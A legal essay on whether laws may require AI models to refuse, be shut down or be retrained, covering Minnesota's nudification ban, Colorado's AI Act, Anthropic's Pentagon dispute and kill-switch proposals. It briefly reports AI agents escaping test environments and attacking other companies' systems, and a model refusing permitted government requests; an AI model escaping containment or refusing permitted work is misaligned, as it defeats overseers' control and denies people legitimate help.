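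## Laws that require a model to refuse

A safeguard that makes a model refuse denies the user a picture or an answer, whereas a hidden watermark leaves the picture as it was. Legislators can present a refusal safeguard as product design, but officials can tell whether it works only by looking at the model's outputs. A developer who challenges the mandate will therefore argue that those outputs are protected speech, and courts have barely begun to rule on that question.

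### Why safety rules reach outputs

Peter Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that safety laws must limit what a model may say because of how language models are made. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict the answers. A legislature therefore can't require safe code, because nobody knows what it would look like. It can only let developers train a model, test the results, and attach consequences to dangerous ones.

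Salib adds that the limits must also cover fairly mild outputs, because users regularly "jailbreak" models, or bypass their safeguards. If a model will explain how to make rat poison, a determined user may be able to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, so regulators need to be able to restrict the rat poison instructions.

Ordinary free speech law would make it very difficult for a state to require a model to refuse requests. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish speech that encourages crime only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A law requiring models to refuse requests for rat poison recipes would not meet that standard, and a model has no intention that a court could examine.

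### Salib's case that outputs are nobody's speech

Salib argues that the strict tests do not apply because no one with First Amendment rights is speaking. He argues that the model has no constitutional rights. He compares its developer to a parent whose child is talking, because the developer built the model to say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought about or would reject. Users, he says, usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, and asking a question isn't the same as speaking the reply. The company that owns the model has only the speech rights of the people behind it, and in his view none of them is speaking either.

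Salib thinks the government's power to restrict outputs has limits, because people have a right to hear things and because they use chatbots as tools for their own writing. If a court viewed outputs as something people want to hear, he thinks the government would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to restrict them. If it viewed the model as a writing tool, intermediate scrutiny would apply. He expects rules against deadly outputs to pass most easily and rules against bigoted outputs to have the most trouble.

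The argument is strongest for answers that nobody at the company foresaw and weaker for refusals. Developers write policies on what their models should decline to do and train the models to follow them, so a refusal is one of the few responses that a company has deliberately chosen, even if it did not choose the words. A legislature that requires additional refusals overrides one of those choices.

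### The case for developers and listeners

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on the choices a developer makes in selecting the training data, setting the aims of training and deciding what the model should refuse. These choices resemble an editor's decisions about what goes into a newspaper. The Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation of their feeds as editing in *Moody v. NetChoice*. It also held in *Hurley* (1995) that the organizers of a Boston parade had a First Amendment right to choose who marched, although they let in nearly everyone and did not check each group's message. Barthold argues that someone who loosely combines many voices can still be a speaker.

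He also recalls that in 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, which he thinks shows that they recognized its editorial decisions in the pictures. But blame is weaker evidence of this than it seems, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes, which aren't editorial decisions.

Barthold's main argument is that people have the same right to read what a machine writes as they have to read foreign mail. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the person receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign publisher had any rights.

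Salib and Barthold agree that listeners' interests matter but disagree about how much. Salib's phrase "legitimate and bona fide" comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to let into the country. The Court deferred to the government largely because Congress has sweeping power over immigration. That power isn't involved when a state tells a California company what its chatbot may say, so I think a court would more likely apply a stricter test, probably at least intermediate scrutiny.

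Whether the user counts as the author of a model's output probably depends on the request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact has not written the answer, but someone who uploads a photograph, describes the change they want, and rejects four versions before accepting a fifth is much closer to being the author.

### *Garcia* and the courts since

The best-known ruling on the question came from Anne Conway, a trial judge in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son died by suicide. He had been talking to one of its chatbots, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech, like the dialogue in a video game.

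In May 2025, Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

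Barthold objects that Conway treated a question Barrett had only raised as if Barrett had answered it. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, disputes the distinction between design and ideas. He notes that Garcia blamed missing safeguards, but that the harm she described came entirely from what the chatbot said. He argues that her claim is therefore a content-based restriction, regardless of its label, and that strict scrutiny should apply.

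Lyons is right about only some of the possible safeguards. A jury could decide whether an app should have checked a customer's age, or limited how long a child could use it, without reading any conversations. But it would have to judge the words of the conversation to decide whether the chatbot should have refused to continue.

The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other courts have since used Barrett's opinion against technology companies, including, according to Barthold, the Ninth Circuit in a 2025 decision also called *NetChoice v. Bonta* and a North Carolina trial court in a case against TikTok. Those cases concerned feeds, in which software chooses and ranks posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot composes the text itself. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a language model's answer is speech.

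### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A nudification tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they trusted had used one on their photographs. One of them said he had used pictures of more than 80 other women. The legislature banned such tools in May, with one vote against.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits the owner of any website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that was not in the original picture of an identifiable person, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person pictured. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person pictured can sue for up to three times their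 losses, plus punitive damages. Services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt.

Companies can comply by any method, but in practice the law requires a refusal safeguard. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, calculated that 100,000 forbidden images could cost a business $50 billion. RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, had sent legislators a study estimating that a prominent social media site's new AI tool produced about 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

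The law covers much more than the conduct the women described. It applies regardless of whether the person in the picture consented, the company knew about the request, or anybody shared the result. It has no exception for medicine, news or art. Its definition of an intimate part comes from the state's criminal code and includes the groin, the inner thigh and the breast. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who read the law as forbidding Grok to edit a photograph of her in a sundress to show her in a bikini, even at her own request.

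Minnesota has not rejected that reading. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that the law would not apply to a photograph of a swimmer in a Speedo but would apply if the software altered a picture of a fully clothed man to put him in one. It argues that the harm is showing a part of someone's body that they had not chosen to show. This reasonably explains the injury when the man objects, but not why the law applies when he made the picture himself. The state answers that consenting adults can simply take a nude photograph instead.

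The state's brief is also inconsistent about satire. xAI gave the example of a politician depicted as a shirtless strongman. The state first replied that a satirist could make that picture with software such as Photoshop, which implies that the law forbids the AI version. It then said that the law exempts all parody, because a reasonable person would not mistake a parody for fact. But the statutory test is whether people would believe that the body part belongs to the politician. Viewers could know that the scene is invented and still think that the chest in the picture is his.

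### Whether the law regulates a tool or a picture

xAI claims that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech because of its content. Minnesota replies that xAI has no speech at stake, since users make the pictures and xAI only supplies a tool. It says xAI can't speak for those users either, because the company bans nudification itself and has sued people for it.

The second reply works for users who want to abuse someone. But xAI also represents users who want lawful edits that it would have to refuse, and it shares their interest in those edits. Minnesota cites *Garcia* to show that an AI app is a product, but doesn't mention that Judge Conway let the defendant in that case assert its users' rights.

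On the level of scrutiny, Minnesota relies on *Corley* (the DVD case) and on a 2024 decision in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the same ban on decryption tools. The state argues that the law regulates a feature that xAI can turn off. The exemption for skilled users supports this argument, because an artist may lawfully make by hand the same image that the law bars Grok from generating.

I don't think *Corley* is a good comparison, because a judge could identify an unlocked disc without watching the film, but nobody can tell whether Grok has broken Minnesota's law without looking at what the picture shows. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a law can require officials to read a sign and still be content-neutral. But that case was about whether a billboard advertised something located elsewhere, while Minnesota's law depends on the subject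 of the image itself.

The law could survive strict scrutiny. xAI concedes that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. The state's brief cites that case as though such images had no First Amendment protection, but the court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law partly because it required intent and lack of consent and exempted things like journalism. As xAI pointed out, the legislature omitted all of those limits from the new law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but turned against the final one for similar reasons.

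The law's application to images of children is much more secure. The Supreme Court has protected computer-generated child pornography that is not obscene and shows no real child, a rule Lyons thinks the Court should reconsider in light of AI. But Minnesota's law covers only identifiable people. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Minnesota, applied strict scrutiny and upheld a conviction for putting a real girl's face on an adult's body in a sexual picture. Because xAI is challenging the law on its face, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with valid ones like this.

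### Rulings about delay

Judge Donovan Frank has ruled twice on xAI's requests without deciding any of this. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, 81 days after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. On July 31, Frank denied a temporary restraining order in the two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026), reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would have sued sooner.

Judge Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. A challenger normally has to address its chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer in the meantime, the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. Frank based his ruling on the last three. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as writing that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the balance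 "tips steeply in favor of the State." He did not discuss xAI's likelihood of success, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

Frank had precedent for taking delay seriously. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, partly because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask. xAI waited about a sixth as long. The state had a better comparison in its ban on prediction markets. The governor signed that ban nearly three weeks after the nudification law, and the two had the same starting date. Opponents of the prediction market ban sued by early June, and a judge ruled before August.

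A plaintiff's delay is a good reason to refuse an emergency order that a court would have to write overnight, but a much weaker reason to leave a law in force for the rest of a lawsuit, especially when the law also affects people who did not cause the delay. xAI said it would have to restrict Grok's editing features in Minnesota, and Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed there before the September ruling. If those changes also blocked lawful edits, users had already been unable to make them for a time, and a later judgment could not undo that loss.

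xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Judges who grant such an order usually think that the challenger has a fair chance of winning, which is encouraging for xAI. But the order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it tells other courts nothing about whether Grok's pictures are speech. The judges may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

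### Colorado's duty of care

xAI had sued another state in the spring. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did not name any forbidden output. It required developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The companies using those systems had a similar duty.

xAI filed its challenge on April 9, 2026, under the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade. The Justice Department intervened in the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law, which was due to take effect on June 30, according to *Colorado's Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling*. The order also protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. It did not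 decide whether the law was valid.

The Justice Department also supported xAI in Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Ten years earlier, it had told a court that making Apple write software regulated conduct. A state defending an AI safeguard can now expect to face the federal government as well as the developer.

xAI's speech claim against Colorado's law is weaker than its claim against Minnesota's in one respect. A score that ranks job applicants is part of a hiring decision, and *FAIR* treated a ban on discriminatory hiring as a regulation of conduct. Barthold, who opposes nearly all limits on outputs, accepts that a state may forbid employers to use a language model to discriminate.

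The claim against Colorado's law is stronger on two other points. First, the state's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool for diversity, so a challenger can argue that the state took a side in a political dispute. Second, xAI's Grok is a general-purpose chatbot. If the duty of care required the company to adjust how Grok talks about groups of people in case an employer later relied on it, the law would affect far more than hiring.

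### Three ways to write the duty

Minnesota prohibited a specific output, Colorado required reasonable care, and a legislature could instead require a specific technical control. Each approach leads to a different argument in court.

A law that names the outputs a model must refuse gives developers the clearest notice and leaves them free to choose a method. But such a law is based on content, so courts would likely apply strict scrutiny unless the outputs belong to a category that the First Amendment already leaves unprotected, such as obscenity, true threats or defamation. A ban on instructions for building a chemical weapon might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding form of review and upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups. A ban on rat poison recipes, Salib's example, would probably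 not survive, because many people have ordinary reasons to want one.

Legislators can also write a narrower ban than Minnesota's. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images covers only images made without consent and lets providers of general tools comply by taking reasonable measures. Allowing providers to comply this way would matter under American law as well. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished a bookseller for having an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. The book itself had no constitutional protection, but a seller who faced that risk would stock only books he had read, leaving his customers fewer to choose from. A provider that faces a $500,000 penalty per picture, however careful it has been, has the same reason to refuse any doubtful request. Minnesota replies that xAI knows its tool produces illegal images. That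 knowledge would justify a penalty for failing to act on it, but the law doesn't require the state to prove such a failure.

A duty of reasonable care avoids this problem because a careful company isn't liable for the occasional failure. It doesn't target any particular message, and it covers so much besides speech that a challenger would struggle to have it struck down on its face. But when the alleged carelessness consists of words, a court has to decide which words a careful company would have blocked. Barthold calls this a "duty to censor." Developers also can't know in advance what a jury will consider careful, which raises vagueness objections and pushes them to refuse too much. Negligence law has always left such judgments to juries, so a court would be more likely to limit the duty in particular cases than to strike it down.

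A specified control is the easiest of the three to defend as product regulation, if it works regardless of subject matter. An age check, the ability to suspend an account, or a filter that the user can switch on would qualify. Minnesota described its ban as the "targeted blocking" that the Supreme Court preferred in *Playboy*. But in that case each household could choose whether to block a channel, a choice that Minnesota's ban does not give users.

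The drawback of requiring a specific control is that nobody knows which one will keep a model safe. Salib compares safety rules for outputs to emissions standards, which set a target and leave carmakers to find the technology. A statute that required one kind of filter could be out of date within a year, and developers would have little reason to build a better one. A filter also needs a list of things to catch, and if the legislature writes that list, it is still naming prohibited outputs.

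California's SB 243 uses more than one of these methods. It requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, which is a specified control. A developer would have difficulty objecting to this requirement, since a crisis line's phone number is short and factual. The law also requires a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, which names an output to prevent. A strict protocol might also stop a chatbot from helping a novelist write about a character's death, or from talking with someone about a brother who died. Lyons expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to limits on self-harm messages and to strike them down. California can answer that companies write their own protocols and could allow conversations about fiction or grief.

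## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on its products, whereas Minnesota and Colorado wanted AI developers to add them. Anthropic refused, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was lawful. Neither court decided whether a government can force a developer to change its model.

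### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser usage terms than the public version. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not object at first. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

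That fall, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

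On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, he formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems under two procurement statutes.

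### The government's case

The Pentagon's basic objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Commanders need to know that a system will work when they call on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

The government also argued that AI models require unusual trust. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing, the Justice Department said that a buyer can take apart and inspect a rifle, but nobody can inspect a model that way, and each new version might contain a guardrail that the developer had not disclosed. The department's lawyer cited a case in which Claude refused permitted requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He also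 said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation.

The CDC example is weak because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The second example is hard to judge, since the government would not say publicly what the executive had asked, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The government stopped relying on its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once it is on military systems.

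Still, a buyer does not need proof of sabotage to prefer another supplier. Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, and the lawsuits were about measures that went beyond that.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because one of the procurement statutes sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* gives three grounds.

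The first was retaliation for speech. A challenger must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same without the speech. Lin noted that nobody had called Anthropic a risk earlier, when the same restrictions applied. A Pentagon memo said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The measures also went far beyond military needs. For example, Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

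The second ground was due process. The government gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond before acting. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse this, since the Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude.

The third was the procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain why less intrusive measures would not work, and he had failed to do so.

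On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on the same three grounds in a final judgment, without a trial. She sided with the government on one significant point, finding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin answered that the government, by its own account, feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so agreeing would not have protected the company. The refusal itself could have caused that distrust, so her answer isn't decisive. The timing is better evidence of retaliation, as is an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal exclusion, saying he thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

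Lin also had to decide how much freedom the government has as a customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a public employer may restrict its employees' speech more than other citizens' speech if its interests as an employer outweigh their interest in speaking. The Supreme Court extended that balancing test to independent contractors in 1996. Lin held that the test did not apply because ordering other companies to cut ties with Anthropic is not contract management. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test applied.

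### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the exclusion under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a term the Pentagon considered essential, not on the company's support for AI regulation. He rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let the company contest them. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

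The disagreement stems partly from differences between the two statutes. The one before Katsas covers the risk that "any person," rather than an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. He held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point alone, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that contractors now risk exclusion for enforcing ordinary license terms. The ruling could also affect safeguards that a legislature requires, because if motive doesn't matter, a model that refuses a military request because of a state law might pose the same "risk" as one that refuses because of its developer's principles.

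The courts also reviewed different measures. Katsas considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered the ban across all agencies and the order to contractors, which are much harder to defend as purchasing decisions.

But the judges also disagreed about the facts. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had blocked government users more than once. Lin found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Her finding addresses the fear about the Claude models already in use, but it addresses the fear about later versions less fully, since a company that trains its models to refuse some tasks could train them to refuse more. Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing of every version before use and on the lack of evidence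 that Anthropic planned such a change. Katsas deferred more to the Pentagon's prediction.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

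### Retaliation and compelled speech

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for things it chose to say, such as Amodei's essay on AI and his public statement of February 26. She did not rule that the government had tried to make the company say anything. In March she left open whether private contract negotiations are protected speech. In August she held that the First Amendment also protected Anthropic's private explanation of its limits to the Pentagon, but she did not extend that protection to its refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

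Her ruling therefore does little to settle what a government may require. A state could still enforce a safeguard law against a developer that had criticized it, but could not impose extra penalties on that developer because of the criticism.

A demand for "all lawful uses" does not fit easily into the law on contract conditions either. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups that received AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That condition reached beyond the funded program to the groups' professed beliefs. The Pentagon's clause covered only the department's own use of the product it was buying. Anthropic could still condemn autonomous weapons and impose its usual terms on everyone else. Hegseth's order to contractors did reach beyond the program, but it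 was a punishment rather than a term of the sale.

*Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, similarly calls the refusal itself principled but not speech. It allows for one exception, because a company that objects to creating custom expression can claim compelled speech under *303 Creative*, the wedding-website case, and Claude is in a sense built out of expression.

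### *303 Creative* and the retraining of a model

Özden develops that exception in a guest post on the same blog. Özden argues that Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude to give the Pentagon what it wanted, and that the government cannot compel this, just as Colorado could not compel a designer to make a website. Anthropic did not make this claim, which would not require showing that the government had retaliated.

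The way Anthropic trains Claude somewhat supports the argument. The company writes a constitution that sets out principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and trains Claude to follow it. Katsas quotes Amodei's description of a model with an "identity, character, values, and personality." If Anthropic were forced to give Claude different values, it would have to replace text that it wrote and believes.

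The facts of this dispute support the argument less well. At the July hearing, the Justice Department's lawyer said the Pentagon had never asked for a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without Anthropic's external limits. Lin likewise found that the two limits were contractual, so Anthropic could have met the demand by signing a contract, without retraining anything. Anthropic would have had its best chance to raise *303 Creative* if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, Claude had then refused a task, and the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to train the refusal away.

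Even then, it matters what the Pentagon would be ordering. The designer in *303 Creative* would have had to create words and pictures celebrating a marriage she did not believe in. If Claude picked out a target and launched a weapon, nobody would take the strike as a statement of Anthropic's views. As in the San Bernardino case, the government would care about the result, not the wording of any document used to produce it. A court could treat the change in training as incidental to regulating conduct, as the Supreme Court did with the law schools' emails in *FAIR*. The surveillance limit is a somewhat better case for Anthropic, because Claude would be reading people's messages and writing reports about them. But those reports would go to government analysts who had asked for them and knew that the company objected.

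The argument would be much more persuasive against an order that prescribed opinions. If the Pentagon made Anthropic train Claude to tell users that a particular war was just, the company would be building a product to deliver the government's message.

If a court applied strict scrutiny to a retraining order, the government would have trouble showing that it had no less restrictive option. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

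### The same argument against a safeguard law

If Özden's argument succeeded, a developer could also use it against a law requiring it to train safeguards into its model. If training expresses a company's values, a company that believes adults should get an answer to any question could object to teaching its model to refuse, just as Anthropic could object to teaching Claude to comply. That would be awkward for Anthropic, which supports more regulation of AI.

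A state could not successfully defend its law just by showing that it applies to every developer. Colorado's law in *303 Creative* was a general ban on discrimination by businesses, and the designer still won.

A mandate could do better by leaving developers a choice of methods. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection: its training, separate safeguards that detect harmful use and can intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. A company that could comply by adding separate safeguards would not have to change its model's values. *303 Creative* would then be much less relevant, although a law that listed forbidden answers would still restrict speech based on its content.

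A safeguard law might also pass strict scrutiny where a retraining order would fail. The Pentagon could buy a less restricted model from another company, in which case Anthropic's refusal would do it little harm. A state that wants to stop chatbots from explaining how to make a nerve agent can't rely on other companies' caution, because one widely available model without the safeguard would defeat the law's purpose.

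## Shutdown requirements, takings and the right to a hearing

The Pentagon wanted Claude to do more than Anthropic would allow. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026 had the opposite aim, and it took effect within hours because Anthropic could already switch its models off, though no law required it to have that ability. A legislature can require developers to be able to stop a model, and it can also let an official order them to stop it. Building the ability takes some engineering, so developers would object to that requirement mainly as property owners. An order to stop can deprive them of the model, and their best objection would be that they had no hearing.

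### SB 1047 and its successors

In 2024, California came close to requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their models. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the means to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" and a written safety plan describing when it would do so, under conditions the developer chose. The attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law, but no official could have ordered a shutdown.

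The first draft defined a full shutdown to include all copies of a model and anything derived from it, without making clear whose computers it meant. That alarmed companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Meta wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses," according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In the final version, lawmakers narrowed the definition to training, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This removed a duty that developers could not meet, but it meant that downloaded copies could keep running after a shutdown. A law that required control over every copy would in practice ban the release of weights, and a developer could cite the encryption export cases against it.

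Shutdowns also affect customers. The bill required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It also required large cloud providers to be able to cut off a customer who was training a covered model.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and might give the public a false sense of security because smaller models could be just as dangerous. He raised no constitutional objection in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the requirements for a safety plan and incident reports but dropped the requirement for a shutdown control.

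By September 2026 Newsom had changed his mind. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a "kill switch," as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The recommendations, published in November, would let the state order a shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They go further than the bill he vetoed because they include the shutdown power.

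Congress may act first. Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed before the next Congress sits in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws, so California's plan might never take effect (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei also supports federal powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

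Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, resembles SB 1047 in its $100 million threshold and its focus on critical infrastructure, but it adds shutdown orders. It covers only companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service or something similar, so it seems to leave out models that a developer uses only internally, and perhaps companies that only publish weights. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise its definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. This would leave the hardest question in SB 1047, how to treat models with published weights, to an agency.

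### Smoke detectors and cable boxes

A developer claiming that a shutdown duty takes its property would first try to show a physical appropriation, because the government must pay for even a small one. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords let a cable company attach equipment to their buildings. The equipment took up very little space, but the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking. It added that the ruling did not affect ordinary building rules, such as a duty to install smoke detectors, as long as they do not make the owner let an outsider occupy part of the building.

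A shutdown control that the developer builds, owns and operates is much more like the smoke detector. A box that the state owned and wired into the company's data center would be closer to the cable equipment. Software that let officials shut off the model themselves would be harder to classify, because code takes up almost no room, but the cable equipment took up very little too.

In *Horne*, the Court applied the same rule to movable goods, the raisins that growers had to hand over. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act would make a developer hand over anything similar. The federal bill would require a company that receives a stop order to preserve its model's weights, but the company would still own them.

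*Cedar Point*, the case about union organizers on farms, extended the rule to temporary entry of up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A developer might cite it against the AI Kill Switch Act's on-site inspections, which would check whether a company had obeyed an order. But the Court said that governments may generally require businesses to accept health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or license. The Act creates no license, so a developer could argue that this exception does not apply, although an inspector who checks that a dangerous system is off looks more like a mine inspector than a union organizer.

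### A hypothetical $10 billion model

If the government does not appropriate any property, a court looks at what the rule costs the owner. Suppose a model will earn its developer $10 billion over two years, at an even rate, and building and maintaining a shutdown control costs 2 percent of that. Each day the model is off costs the developer about $13.7 million in lost earnings.

| What the government requires | Developer's loss | Share of value |
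|---|---|---|
| A shutdown control | $200 million | 2% |
| An 18-day stop, as in June 2026 | About $250 million | 2.5% |
| A six-month stop | $2.5 billion | 25% |
| A permanent stop from the day of release | $10 billion | 100% |

Two percent is a generous estimate for the control. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can already halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and Anthropic's compliance in June shows that it can withdraw a model the same day.

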